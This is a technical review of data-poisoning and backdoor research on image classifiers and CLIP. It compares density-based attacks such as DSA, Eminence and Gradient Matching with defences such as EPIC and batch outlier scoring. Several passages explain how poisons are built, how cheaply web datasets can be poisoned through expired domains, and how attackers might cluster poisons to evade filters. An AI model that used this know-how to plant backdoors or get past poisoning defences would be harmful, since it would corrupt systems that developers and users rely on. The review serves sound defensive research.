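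Suppose a linear spam filter is trained on clean email that never contains a certain obscure character. The clean data then don't determine the filter's weight for that character. An attacker can set this weight by adding spam that contains the character and is labelled as legitimate, and the filter's other weights can stay as they were. In general, if the clean data occupy only *s* dimensions of a *d*-dimensional space, a linear classifier has a memorisation capacity of at least *d* − *s*. With enough unused dimensions, the attacker doesn't need to know where the data lie, because a random direction will mostly point away from them.

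The number of poisoned points needed depends on the richness of the model family and the success rate the attacker wants, not on the amount of clean data, so the poisoning rate can shrink towards zero as the clean dataset grows. This is consistent with the mixture formula, in which *s*(*x*) is 1 wherever *p*(*x*) is exactly zero, at any poisoning rate above zero. If some clean data lies where the poisoned points do, the attacker can't count on a vanishing poisoning rate being enough, and Wang, Kundu and colleagues left open when it is.

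Two of Manoj and Blum's examples show the limits of the connection between backdoors and sparsity. In the first, linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin are trained on data that fill a convex region without gaps. They have no spare capacity, so no backdoor exists. In the second, clean data are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, and the model may switch its label more often than the true rule does. The line has no gaps, but the model has spare capacity because it can use two extra switches to relabel a single point. That point has probability zero under clean data, even though clean data can lie arbitrarily close to it on both sides. Sparse regions make the attack easier, but in this framework a flexible enough model can have room for a backdoor even in the middle of dense data.

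### Borders between classes, and which images to poison

The example so far put the triggered cat at a point where clean data never has the target label. The requirement is much weaker near the border between two classes. Suppose 40% of the clean data at some point has the label "truck". To push the total share of "truck" labels there above half at 1% poisoning, the attacker needs clean density to be below about a twentieth of triggered density, compared with a ninety-ninth where *c* = 0. Borders between classes also tend to be sparse in feature space, because training pulls the classes apart.

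Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *The Eminence in Shadow*, built an attack called Eminence on this idea. For each pair of classes, they define a thin band halfway between the two class averages in feature space. Their trigger moves the features of all triggered images, whatever their class, into a small ball that should lie in all of these bands. A few training examples there, labelled as the target class, are supposed to shift that class's border until it includes the whole ball. These poisons have low clean density and are clustered.

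At its default poisoning rate of 0.01%, the attack adds only about five images to a training set the size of CIFAR-10's. Feng and colleagues report success rates between 94% and 100% on that dataset for three convolutional networks, whether or not the poisons kept their original labels. The success rate was sometimes as low as 87% when the networks had a different design and the attacker did not know which design the victim used. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the convolutional networks lost between 2 and 8 percentage points of clean accuracy, more than the loss of under half a point given in the paper's summary.

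These results are evidence that the attack works, but weaker evidence that low density is the reason. Feng and colleagues prove that the ball lies in the bands only by assuming that its centre is about equally far from the different class averages. Their proof that a few poisons suffice assumes that each poison moves the border independently, and in the right direction on average. None of the six defences in their main experiments removes training points by density. Setting *k* = 5 would be enough to expose a cluster of five poisons if it really is in a gap.

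An attacker who doesn't want to optimise a trigger can instead choose which images to put it on. Earlier studies of this choice mostly looked for the images that make the attack most effective. In a later study, He and colleagues focused more on which images a defender would notice. They found that most randomly chosen images are typical of their class, with features near the class average. After the attacker adds a trigger and relabels these images, most of their features end up separate from those of the target class. The closer an image was to its own class average in a clean network, the further it tended to be from the target class average in the backdoored one.

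He and colleagues instead poison borderline images, to which a network trained on clean data gives the true class and the target class nearly equal confidence. They also used these images in their pixel-distance test. In their plots, these poisons land nearer to the clean members of the target class than randomly chosen poisons do. In the mixture argument, Wang, Li and Wong want triggered images to be far from clean data because the backdoor is then easier to learn and harder to erase, whereas He and colleagues want them close to the target class because a filter is then less likely to flag them. An attacker who expects a density filter has to weigh these two gains against each other.

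### What happened when Wang, Li and Wong built the attack

Wang, Li and Wong tested DSA on MNIST, CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet and GTSRB, a collection of traffic sign photographs, with 0.5%, 1% or 5% of the training set poisoned. Without any defence, DSA succeeded between 97.8% and 100% of the time. Several older attacks did about as well, and BadNets never fell below 96%. This is to be expected from the mixture argument, since a visible patch already moves an image to a region where clean images rarely occur.

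The difference appeared after fine-tuning, in which a defender who suspects a backdoor trains the finished network a little further on clean examples. Wang, Li and Wong gave the defender a clean set 2% of the size of the training set. They reasoned that fine-tuning can correct the network only where there are clean examples, so a backdoor in a sparse region should survive. Against FST, which they call the strongest of the three fine-tuning methods they tried, DSA kept a success rate of 31% to 100%. The six rival attacks in the main comparison mostly fell to single digits, and none kept more than 13.8%. The table shows these results, in per cent at 1% poisoning, and those for a second method, FE-tuning.

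| Dataset | DSA, no defence | DSA after FST | Best rival after FST | DSA after FE-tuning | Best rival after FE-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 96.7 | 0.2 | 61.3 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 79.4 | 8.6 | 62.4 | 9.6 |
| GTSRB | 99.5 | 40.2 | 0.4 | 81.3 | 80.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 99.9 | 43.3 | 3.1 | 41.1 | 13.6 |

DSA is harder to remove by FST than its rivals are. The margin is about 30 points on TinyImageNet at 0.5% poisoning and nearly 100 on MNIST, both outside the 50 to 85 points that Wang, Li and Wong claim for all settings. FE-tuning removed more of DSA than FST did on three of the four datasets. On GTSRB, a rival with image-specific triggers survived FE-tuning about as well as DSA at 1% poisoning, and better at 5% (90% against 75%). Wang, Li and Wong describe FE-tuning as retraining only the feature extractor in the main text but only the last layer in the appendix, so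 it is unclear which they used.

Neither the main text nor the appendix reports a test of DSA against a density filter. The closest test uses SampDetox, which applies small perturbations to find and clean up suspected poisons before training. On CIFAR-10, it cut DSA's success rate to 17%. That was the highest rate among the attacks tested, but far below the 59% or more that DSA kept on the same dataset after any of the fine-tuning methods. Fine-tuning works poorly in sparse regions because it needs clean examples there. A filter that compares training points with a trusted clean sample doesn't need them, since it flags points where clean data is sparse. DSA's resistance to fine-tuning is therefore little reason to expect it to resist that kind of filter equally well.

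The experiments do not rule out that DSA survives because many of its triggered images would fool even a clean network. *L*<sub>2</sub> contains the factor 1 − *c*, so the attacker can make it small without using sparse regions, by finding small changes that already make a clean network label an image "truck". Wang, Li and Wong estimate *c* with their own neural network and add a term that directly rewards such changes. Small changes that fool one network often fool others. If many of the triggered images would fool a network that had never seen a poison, fine-tuning on clean data could not be expected to stop the attack. Wang, Li and Wong do not report the obvious checks, which are to try the triggered images on a clean network and to run the attack without its density terms.

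Wang, Li and Wong also designed triggers using five classifiers of decreasing size. The attack success rate before defence stayed above 99% with all five, but after FE-tuning it was 79% with the largest classifier and only 13% with the smallest. They conclude that a backdoor designed with a weaker classifier relies on more limited features, which fine-tuning can disrupt more easily. The same pattern would appear if much of the attack's persistence came from fooling clean networks, since a trigger designed with a small classifier is less likely to fool a large one.

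### Where the argument stops applying

The experiment with five classifiers weakens the attacker's classifier, so it doesn't test what happens when the victim is not Bayes-optimal, although Wang, Li and Wong present it as doing so. Unlike a Bayes-optimal model, which treats each point on its own evidence, a real network generalises. It may learn from a few hundred examples that a small patch in the corner means "truck" and apply this to patched images far from any poison. A real backdoor may therefore succeed at points where poisons are not the local majority, which makes attack success weaker evidence of poisoned neighbours.

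The second assumption is that the attacker relabels the poisons, so that they and the attacker's later triggered inputs come from the same distribution *q*. A clean-label attacker puts the trigger on trucks during training and on cats afterwards. The triggered trucks and cats lie in different regions unless, as in Eminence, the trigger draws their features together. Such an attack depends on the network carrying the trigger's effect over from trucks to cats. This gives the attacker a plausible reason to pick atypical trucks, because the network has to rely on the trigger to fit the label if the picture hardly looks like a truck. The plots by He and colleagues show relabelled images, so they do not test this idea.

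An indiscriminate attacker, by contrast, wants *L*<sub>1</sub> to be large, and so gains from placing poisons where clean data is dense. Poisons in empty space do no harm to ordinary inputs if the victim is Bayes-optimal. But a linear classifier cannot fit a distant point separately, so a single extreme example shifts its predictions everywhere.

A targeted attack has no trigger, so the attacker can't move the input to a sparser region. The rival firm's bid arrives as its author wrote it. If many clean emails resemble the bid, a Bayes-optimal filter will misclassify it only if poisoned emails outnumber the clean ones near it.

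## Targeted poisons that become isolated in gradient space

A targeted attacker cannot move the chosen input to a sparser region, but can change how the model treats it. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, ICML 2022) claims that the poisons responsible for this change become isolated in gradient space early in training. The paper is the most direct statement of the idea that harmful poisons lie in sparse regions. Its defence, EPIC (Effective Poison Identification), repeatedly drops isolated examples while the model trains.

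### Imitating a mislabelled image

Suppose an attacker wants a network to classify one photograph of a frog as a ship. The simplest way is to add the photograph to the training set with the label "ship". A clean-label attacker instead takes real pictures of ships and changes their pixels slightly, so that training on them has much the same effect as training on the mislabelled frog.

Let *g*<sub>t</sub> be the gradient that the frog photograph would have if its label were "ship", and *g*<sub>i</sub> the gradient of the *i*-th poison. To a first approximation, a poison's share of a training step makes the network more willing to call the frog a ship in proportion to the inner product *g*<sub>t</sub> · *g*<sub>i</sub>, which is large when the two gradients point the same way. With *m* poisons, the attacker therefore wants

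*g*<sub>t</sub> ≈ (1/*m*) Σ<sub>i</sub> *g*<sub>i</sub>,

and wants it to stay true as the parameters change during training.

Gradient Matching uses a network already trained on clean data and directly adjusts the poisons until their summed gradient points in nearly the same direction as *g*<sub>t</sub>. Sleeper Agent applies the same method to a backdoor whose trigger is not visible in the poisons.

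Bullseye Polytope works in feature space, where it arranges the poisons around the target so that the target lies near their centre. This also imitates the gradient. If the network ends in a linear layer, the gradient for that layer's weights is

(*p* − *e*<sub>y</sub>) φ(*x*)<sup>T</sup>,

where *p* lists the probabilities that the network gives to the classes and *e*<sub>y</sub> has a 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere. If a poisoned ship had exactly the same features as the frog, the layer would give both the same probabilities. With the label "ship" on both, their gradients would be identical.

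### Why the imitators might stand alone

This argument seems at first to imply that poisons should cluster. If the gradients of two poisons are both within a distance *r* of the target's gradient, they are within 2*r* of each other. Gradients that matched the target's exactly would be identical.

Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman reply that the poisons start from different pictures, and the attacker can change each one only slightly. During training, the gradient of a successful poison moves away from those of ordinary ships and towards that of the mislabelled frog. Each poison's gradient takes a different path, so for a while it resembles neither the ships' gradients nor those of the other poisons. The researchers measured gradients in a network attacked with Gradient Matching. After a few epochs (passes through the training data) and before the network had learned the attack, the successful poisons'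 gradients became more similar to the target's but very different from one another.

This is possible because, in a high-dimensional space, the average of many gradients can closely match the target's gradient even when none of them does individually. Suppose 40 poisons have gradients of equal length, each with a cosine similarity of 0.3 to the target's gradient, and are otherwise unrelated. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) Any two poison gradients then have a similarity of only 0.09, so they are nearly at right angles. Averaging all 40 mostly cancels the unrelated parts and keeps the part they share with the target, so the average has a similarity of 0.89 to the target's gradient.

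So the argument for isolation depends on each poison matching the target's gradient only loosely. If an attacker could make every poison match it closely, the poisons would form a cluster.

Poisons that are isolated in gradient space can also look ordinary by other measures. *Witches' Brew* (2020), which introduced Gradient Matching, describes its poisons as distributed like clean data, so that filtering them is almost random guessing. The paper's evidence includes each poison's distance from its class average in feature space, but that distance doesn't measure which way the poison would push the parameters.

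### The algorithm

EPIC first trains the network on all the data for a warm-up period. Before this warm-up, the gradients do not separate the harmful poisons from the rest. In the main experiments the warm-up lasts 10, 20 or 30 epochs, with longer warm-ups for more aggressive filtering.

It then computes a gradient for every training example. Comparing the full gradients of 50,000 images would be very expensive, so EPIC uses the gradient with respect to the input of the last layer. For the usual kind of classifier, with last-layer weights *W*, this is

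*W*<sup>T</sup>(*p* − *e*<sub>y</sub>).

Next, the algorithm chooses medoids within each class. A medoid is a real data point that stands for the points around it. EPIC looks for a set *S* of medoids that makes the total distance

Σ<sub>i</sub> min<sub>j∈S</sub> ‖*g*<sub>i</sub> − *g*<sub>j</sub>‖

small, where the sum runs over all examples in the class and ‖*g*<sub>i</sub> − *g*<sub>j</sub>‖ is the distance between two gradients. Finding the best set is computationally infeasible for large data, so EPIC adds medoids one at a time, always taking the point that reduces the total most. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman restate the problem as one of maximising a score, for which this greedy procedure achieves at least 63% of the best possible value.

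Finally, EPIC assigns every example to its nearest medoid in the same class and permanently removes each medoid that has no other example assigned to it. Training continues on the remaining data, and EPIC repeats the process with fresh gradients every ten epochs when training lasts 200, every two when it lasts 40, and every epoch in transfer learning, where the developer starts from an already trained network.

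Medoids make up 10% to 30% of the data. A CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 images has 500 to 1,500 medoids, so a typical group has only three to ten members.

The shortened gradient makes the distances faster to compute, but it also changes what isolation means. Since *W* is the same for every image, an image's position depends only on its label and the predicted probabilities. Two very different ships with the same predictions occupy the same point, even though their full gradients differ. With ten classes, the space has at most nine dimensions, because the entries of *p* − *e*<sub>y</sub> sum to zero. This makes density easier to estimate, but 40 poisons cannot all be at nearly right angles to one another in nine dimensions. The geometric argument therefore explains isolation among full gradients better than it explains why EPIC finds the poisons. An image stands out in EPIC's space when its mixture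 of predicted probabilities is unusual for its label.

### One round on seven points

Suppose a class has six clean images and one poison, and each gradient is a single number. The clean images have gradients of 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 13, and the poison has a gradient of 30. EPIC has to choose three medoids.

The point at 10 is the best first choice, with a total distance of 51. Adding the point at 1 reduces the total to 26, and adding the poison at 30 reduces it to 6. The medoid at 1 represents the images at 0, 1 and 2, and the medoid at 10 represents those at 10, 11 and 13. The poison represents only itself, so EPIC removes it.

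Small changes alter the outcome considerably:

| Poisons | Medoids chosen | Points removed |
|---|---|---|
| One, at 30 | 3 | The poison |
| One, at 30 | 4 | The poison and the clean image at 13 |
| Two, at 30 and 31 | 4 | Only the clean image at 13 |
| Two, at 30 and 36 | 4 | Both poisons |

Choosing more medoids makes EPIC remove clean data, because points at the edge of a group start to count as isolated. In the third row, the two poisons share a medoid, so EPIC keeps both but removes a clean image. In the last row, the poisons are further apart than neighbouring clean images are, so each gets its own medoid and EPIC removes both.

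EPIC can therefore catch a loose group of poisons, but it can miss a poison that has even one close neighbor. In this respect it resembles a k-distance filter with *k* = 1, though the number of medoids and the spacing of the clean data also matter.

### Most of the poisons did nothing

Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman distinguish effective poisons from ineffective ones. The effective poisons as a group are enough to make the attack succeed, and the remaining poisons fail without them. The researchers looked for the smallest such group among 500 poisons by trying different combinations. In Gradient Matching attacks on a network trained from scratch, only 8% of the poisons, or about 40 images, were effective. In transfer learning with Bullseye Polytope, the share was around 90%.

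They attribute the difference to how much the attacker has to match. In transfer learning, the earlier layers stay fixed, so the attacker needs to imitate only the last layer's gradient. Training from scratch changes the whole network, whose gradient has far more components, and small pixel changes can match it well for only a few starting images.

The ineffective poisons did not become isolated. The attack had pushed them all towards the same target without getting them close, so their gradients grew more similar and they formed larger groups. The claim that poisons lie in sparse regions therefore applies only to the effective poisons, which were a small minority in from-scratch training. A filter could stop the attack while leaving most of the 500 poisons in the training set, so the share of poisons it removes is a poor measure of how well it works.

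Filters that dropped the examples with the highest error, or those with the least confident predictions, removed more clean images and missed many of the effective poisons. This makes sense because a network may confuse many dogs with cats, and these dogs have high error but many neighbors in gradient space. The plots for EPIC show that when training from scratch, most effective poisons had no other examples assigned to their medoids by epoch 10, and most of the rest reached this point by epoch 20. In transfer learning, this took one or two epochs.

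The transfer-learning result is more surprising, because the argument about distances implies that the poisons should be fairly close together if nearly all of them match a short gradient well. One possible explanation is that, as in the last row of the table above, the network already classifies the clean images well, so their gradients are packed near zero and even a loose cluster of poisons is sparse by comparison.

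### The original tests

In their main test, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman used 100 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 that the inventors of Gradient Matching had prepared. Each had one target image and 500 poisons (1% of the dataset), and no pixel value could change by more than 8/255 of its range. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, from scratch for 200 epochs. Gradient Matching succeeded on 45% of the targets without a defence and on 1% with EPIC. EPIC also lowered test accuracy from 94.95% to 90.26%.

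EPIC also did well in transfer learning. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 86 of 100 cases without EPIC and in 1% with it, while accuracy rose from 94.69% to 94.80%. When the whole pre-trained network was fine-tuned, the attack's success rate fell from 80% to zero over 20 datasets. The success rate of Feature Collision, an older attack that moves each poison's features towards the target's, fell from 40% to zero, also over 20 datasets.

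Sleeper Agent was harder to stop. Over 20 datasets, with twice the permitted pixel change, the network gave the attacker's output for 78.54% of triggered images without a defence and for 11.55% with EPIC. EPIC also lowered accuracy from 94.42% to 88.28%.

The next table compares defences against Gradient Matching over 200 epochs. Spectral signatures and activation clustering look for groups of suspicious examples in the network's learned features. Differentially private training limits each example's influence and adds noise.

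| Defence | Attack success | Test accuracy | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 94.95% | 1 h 18 min |
| Spectral signatures | 10% | 92.99% | 3 h 22 min |
| Activation clustering | 11% | 90.88% | 2 h 33 min |
| Differentially private training | 2% | 80.71% | 1 h 23 min |
| EPIC, 10% medoids | 2.3% | 92.50% | 1 h 50 min |
| EPIC, 20% medoids | 1.0% | 89.71% | 1 h 35 min |
| EPIC, 30% medoids | 0.7% | 87.05% | 1 h 28 min |

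EPIC with 10% medoids is the most attractive of these. Raising the share of medoids from 10% to 30% lowers accuracy by more than five percentage points and prevents fewer than two more attacks per hundred. The paper claims that EPIC needs almost no extra time, but these runs took 13% to 41% longer than undefended training.

Some slower defences were practical only in a shorter test of 40 epochs, in which the undefended attack succeeded 25% of the time. Deep k-NN, which removes examples whose labels disagree with those of their neighbours in feature space, reduced the attack's success rate only to 21%. Adversarial poisoning, which generates new poisons during training and teaches the network to resist them, reduced it to 1% with 90.67% accuracy. EPIC reached 1% only with 30% medoids, and its accuracy was lower, at 87.03%, but adversarial poisoning took about seven times as long.

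Gradient Matching succeeded against 90% of 20 targets when the permitted pixel change was doubled to 16/255. EPIC reduced the success rate to 10% with the smallest set of medoids and to zero with the next larger set.

The results tables do not include a defence that removes the same number of images at random. Some of the fall in attack success could therefore come from training on less data. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the plots show that EPIC dropped effective poisons much faster than clean images.

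### What the convergence theorem guarantees

*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* also contains a theorem about training on the reduced data. Let *L*(θ) be the total error on the full training set, η the learning rate, ρ the largest change in the gradient caused by dropping points, and *G* an upper limit on the gradient's length. The theorem says that after *t* steps

*L*(θ<sub>t</sub>) ≤ (1 − ημ)<sup>t</sup> *L*(θ<sub>0</sub>) + ρ(2*G* − ρ) / 2μ.

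The first term shrinks towards zero as training continues. The second term remains, but it is small if dropping the points hardly changes the gradient.

The main assumption is that ½‖∇*L*(θ)‖² ≥ μ*L*(θ) for some positive μ at every θ that training reaches. The gradient is then small only where the error is small too, so training cannot get stuck at a bad solution. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman argue that this is likely to hold after the warm-up. They define ρ as a change in the gradient's length (its norm), but the bound makes sense only if ρ measures the distance between the two gradients. Otherwise the reduced data could push the network in the opposite direction while ρ stayed at zero.

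The paper supports the claim that ρ is small with an experiment, because the theorem does not show it. The gradient of the images that EPIC kept was much closer to the full gradient than the gradients of random subsets of the same size were. If ρ were as large as *G*, the floor would be *G*²/2μ, which the error cannot exceed anyway under the main assumption.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee protection against poisoning. *L* includes the error on the poisons, so it can be low even when the model has learned them. The theorem covers only training data, while the 4.7-point fall in accuracy occurred on test images.

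### Later tests

The strongest evidence against EPIC comes from *PureGen* (Bhat, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which proposed a rival defence that uses generative models to clean every training image. EPIC performed much worse in *PureGen*'s tests than in the original ones. The table shows attack success and test accuracy before and after applying EPIC.

| Attack | Original success | Original accuracy | Re-test success | Re-test accuracy |
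|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Matching, from scratch | 45% → 1% | 94.95% → 90.26% | 44% → 10% | 94.84% → 85.14% |
| Bullseye Polytope, last layer only | 86% → 1% | 94.69% → 94.80% | 98% → 63% | 70.09% → 60.86% |
| Bullseye Polytope, whole network | 80% → 0% | 92.24% → 92.38% | 46% → 42% | 89.84% → 81.95% |

The first row is the closest to a replication, since both tests used 100 Gradient Matching attacks on a ResNet-18 at 1% poisoning. Without a defense, the two tests gave nearly the same results. With EPIC, ten times as many attacks succeeded in the re-test as in the original, and accuracy fell twice as much. A different number of medoids would not explain this, because in the original results fewer attacks succeeded when accuracy fell more.

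The Bullseye Polytope rows are less comparable. The last-layer re-test used CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and the whole-network re-test used a poisoning rate of 10%, ten times the original. A higher rate can put more poisons close together, where an isolation rule would be expected to work less well. But the 98% to 63% result came at a 1% rate, so the higher rate cannot be the only reason.

Bhat and colleagues also tested Narcissus, a clean-label backdoor attack. EPIC reduced its average success rate from 43.95% to 27.31%, and its success rate in the worst class from 93.59% to 84.71%. On a network designed to train in only ten epochs, EPIC cut Narcissus's success rate from 76.39% to 10.58%, but accuracy fell from 93.95% to 24.88%. Such a short schedule leaves little time for a warm-up followed by gradual removal.

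Developers of a rival defence have little reason to tune EPIC carefully, so it may be able to perform better than this. Still, ordinary JPEG compression, which they did not invent, stopped every Gradient Matching attack in the same comparison, with 90.00% accuracy. So did a method from *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (2022), with 91.15% accuracy. The three researchers who developed EPIC created this later defence, which adds noise to images instead of dropping them. *PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025) lists the same EPIC figures, but it comes from the same research group as the comparison, and its table adds no new test.

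De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024), in *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, found the opposite pattern. EPIC stopped every attack by Feature Collision, Bullseye Polytope and Gradient Matching, but it greatly reduced accuracy. They trained only the last layer, on 50 clean images per class that the earlier layers had not been trained on. A network trained on clean data reached 89.45% accuracy. With EPIC, accuracy was between 70% and 74% at 10% medoids, and between 16% and 33% at 30%. A model that is wrong about most images can miss the attacker's chosen label by accident, so the attacks' failure at the 30% setting is weak evidence that EPIC found the poisons.

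They attribute the difference from the original results to the data. In the original transfer tests, the last layer trained on the whole of CIFAR-10, which the earlier layers had already learned from. Dropping scattered images from its classes of 5,000 did no harm. In a class of 50, dropping one clean image removes 2% of the clean examples, and the poisons made up 14% of the dataset, so they could outnumber the clean images in their class.

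De Gaspari and colleagues also showed that effective Gradient Matching poisons can be dense in another space. They described each image by the average and variance of the signals at several depths of the network. In this space, the effective poisons labelled "ship" formed a cluster almost exactly on top of the frogs, while many of the failed poisons remained among the ships. Their own filter doesn't need poisons to be isolated, because it removes images that are closer to the average of another class than to that of their labelled class. On the same network, it cut the three attacks' success rates to between 1% and 6%, with an accuracy of about 89.4%.

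Two further tests were more favourable to EPIC. In *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which used photographs of birds and faces, EPIC removed almost all the poisons, but it removed the rarest group of legitimate images at a similar rate. Backdoor attacks succeeded about 0.1% of the time, while Gradient Matching still succeeded on two of 15 targets (13.3%). Any misclassified target counted as a success, so the network might have got these two wrong without any poison.

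*Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* (2024) describes an attack that targets all photographs of a chosen object instead of one fixed image. The attack affected about 90% of these photographs without a defence and 20% with EPIC.

The choice of targets also affects these averages. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) reports 72,000 runs of Gradient Matching on CIFAR-10. For pictures of planes, the attack succeeded 93.83% of the time on the easiest targets and 47.28% on the hardest. A low average attack success rate against EPIC over a mixture of targets therefore doesn't show how well EPIC protects the most vulnerable ones.

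Together, the later results support the claim that EPIC often removes harmful poisons, but not that it reliably does so with little loss. The original figures for transfer learning depend heavily on having thousands of familiar images per class, and the closest re-test did not reproduce the from-scratch result.

### Attackers who cluster their gradients

Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman acknowledge that effective poisons with clustered gradients would defeat EPIC, and they consider two ways an attacker could produce them. The first is to optimise the poisons so that their gradients stay similar throughout training. They say this would take a prohibitive amount of computation, because the attacker would have to simulate much of the training repeatedly, and they expect the resulting poisons to be weaker. The second is to choose starting images whose gradients end up together. They say that choosing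 images that look alike is not enough, because the gradients of similar images can still evolve differently during training, and they leave a more careful choice to future work.

These are reasons to expect difficulty, but the paper tests neither method. Its threat model assumes the attacker knows the defence, but none of the attacks tested was optimised against EPIC. The poisons in the later comparisons were not designed to form gradient clusters either, and there appears to be no published test of poisons that were.

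How well EPIC would work also depends on what the attacker can do. In the original threat model, the attacker can alter existing images but cannot add new ones. Where anyone can upload data, an attacker could add near-duplicates of an effective poison, which would have similar gradients from the start and so might not become isolated. Removing near-duplicates before training would be a natural precaution, but EPIC does not include it.

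## Backdoor poisons with sparse neighbourhoods in image-caption data

Random subsampling can expose a cluster of poisons, as in the example with 20 poisons on a line. Huang and colleagues used this effect to look for backdoor poisons in the training data of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. They found that the poisons had much sparser neighbourhoods than clean examples. This is the most direct evidence that backdoor poisons can lie in sparse regions, although the result depends on how many poisons the defender looks at together.

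### How a backdoor gets into CLIP

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a caption into a list of the same length, so that the two can be compared. During training, CLIP receives a batch of *N* image-caption pairs at a time. If *u*<sub>i</sub> is the list for the *i*-th image and *v*<sub>i</sub> the list for its caption, both scaled to length one, the error for that image is

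−log [ exp(*u*<sub>i</sub> · *v*<sub>i</sub> / τ) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*u*<sub>i</sub> · *v*<sub>j</sub> / τ) ],

where the sum runs over all *N* captions and τ is a constant that controls how strongly near misses count. The error is small when the image is close to its own caption and far from the others. A matching term does the same for each caption. To classify a photograph with the finished model, a user writes one caption for each class, such as "a photo of a banana", and takes the caption closest to the photograph.

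Image-caption data has no class labels to falsify, so the attacker changes captions instead. In an example from *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the attacker adds a trigger to a photograph of a deer and replaces its caption with one about a cat. After training on enough such pairs, CLIP places any image that contains the trigger near captions about cats.

According to Huang and colleagues, an attacker can reach an almost perfect success rate by poisoning 0.01% of the training set. In CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned images from the web, that is about 300 pairs. Such datasets are often distributed as lists of web addresses, so anyone who buys an expired domain can change what later users download from it. Huang and colleagues estimate that acquiring 0.01% of a dataset this way can cost as little as $10.

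### Score, drop, retrain

The defender first trains CLIP on the untrusted data, including the poisons, and uses it to compute a representation of every training image. The defender then shuffles the dataset into random batches and, within each batch, gives every image a density-based outlier score such as SLOF or DAO. Both scores compare an image's k-distance with those of its neighbours. Finally, the defender drops the image-caption pairs with the highest scores and trains a new model on the rest. The method needs no class labels or hand-checked sample.

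Scoring in batches is also fast. Huang and colleagues used batches of 2,048 images with *k* = 16. Comparing every image in CC3M with every other would take about nine trillion distance calculations, while comparing images only within batches takes about six billion. The filter can clean CC3M in 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 processors. This excludes training the first model, which adds a lot of computation for a developer who would otherwise have trained only once.

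The first model has learned the backdoor, so the poisons have affected where it places them, which may help the defender. Training pulls the deer photograph towards captions about cats, although it still looks like a deer, and it may end up where few clean images of either animal lie. *Test-Time Poisoned Sample Detection by Exploiting Shallow Malicious Matching in Backdoored CLIP* reports a related difference in images given to a trained model. Clean images lie close to the predicted caption and to other captions with the same meaning, while triggered images match CLIP's text features only shallowly.

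### Why batches expose poisons that cluster

All 300 poisons share a trigger and have similar captions, so they may well lie close together and hide one another if the defender scores the whole dataset at once. Huang and colleagues use batches of 1,024 to illustrate what changes when the defender scores a random batch. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the chance that none of the other 1,023 images in a poison's batch is poisoned is

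(1 − 0.0001)<sup>1,023</sup> ≈ 0.90.

In the larger batches they used for detection, the chance is about 81%. But a poison doesn't have to be alone to stand out. With *k* = 16, at least one of its neighbours is clean as long as the batch contains at most 15 other poisons. The next table shows how often this happens in a batch of 2,048.

| Poisoning rate | Average number of other poisons | Chance of no other poison | Chance of at most 15 others |
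|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 81% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 13% | nearly 100% |
| 0.5% | 10 | under 0.01% | 94% |
| 1% | 20 | practically none | 13% |
| 5% | 102 | practically none | practically none |
| 10% | 205 | practically none | practically none |

A few poisoned neighbours make little difference to a poison's outlier score, as a small example shows. Suppose that a poison's k-distance is 1.5 times that of each clean neighbour and equal to that of each poisoned neighbour, and that the data around the clean neighbours vary in ten dimensions. SLOF averages these ratios over the 16 neighbours, while DAO raises them to the tenth power before averaging.

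| Poisons among the 16 neighbours | SLOF | DAO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 57.7 |
| 1 | 1.47 | 54.1 |
| 8 | 1.25 | 29.3 |
| 15 | 1.03 | 4.5 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

With 15 poisoned neighbours, the poison is almost indistinguishable from an ordinary point under SLOF, but its DAO score is still well above 1 because the one clean neighbour dominates the average. With no clean neighbours, neither score distinguishes the poison from an ordinary point. Real scores are noisier, because the defender has to estimate the dimension from only 16 distances and the scores of clean images also vary.

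### What happens at higher poisoning rates

Although the poisons' k-distances fall as their share of a batch rises, Huang and colleagues report detecting them even when 10% of the dataset is poisoned, by using a larger *k*. At that rate, a batch of 2,048 contains about 205 poisons. Detection failed with *k* = 16 because a poison's 16 nearest neighbours can all be poisons. It succeeded with *k* = 256 because each poison has only about 204 other poisons in its batch, so at least about 52 of its 256 nearest neighbours must be clean.

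The results at 5% are harder to explain. A batch contains about 102 poisons, far more than 16, but the AUC, a measure of how well the scores separate poisons from clean data, was still close to 100% with *k* = 16. There are enough poisons to fill one another's neighbourhoods, but they may not do so, because attackers make them from different photographs and the trigger may not bring them close enough together. As the example above shows, a few clean neighbours in denser surroundings can keep DAO high. Doubling the number of poisons to 205 might then push out the last clean neighbours. This would fit both results, but we cannot confirm it from the poisoning rates alone.

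A defender can't always use *k* = 256, because that is an eighth of the batch, and such a large *k* also makes large groups of rare but clean images appear sparse.

Still, because points are scored within batches, an attacker needs many more poisons to surround each one with others. Filling a poison's 16 nearest places takes 17 poisons in a batch, and to average that many, the attacker must poison about 0.8% of the data. In CC3M this is about 25,000 pairs, compared with the 300 that would be enough without the filter. Uploading the poisons together doesn't help, because the defender shuffles the data first. Huang and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack of their own, but a defence's inventors have less incentive to break it than an outsider has.

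### How well the scores rank the poisons

The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen poison gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean example. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%. Huang and colleagues report an AUC of 99.86% for a patch trigger and a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image network.

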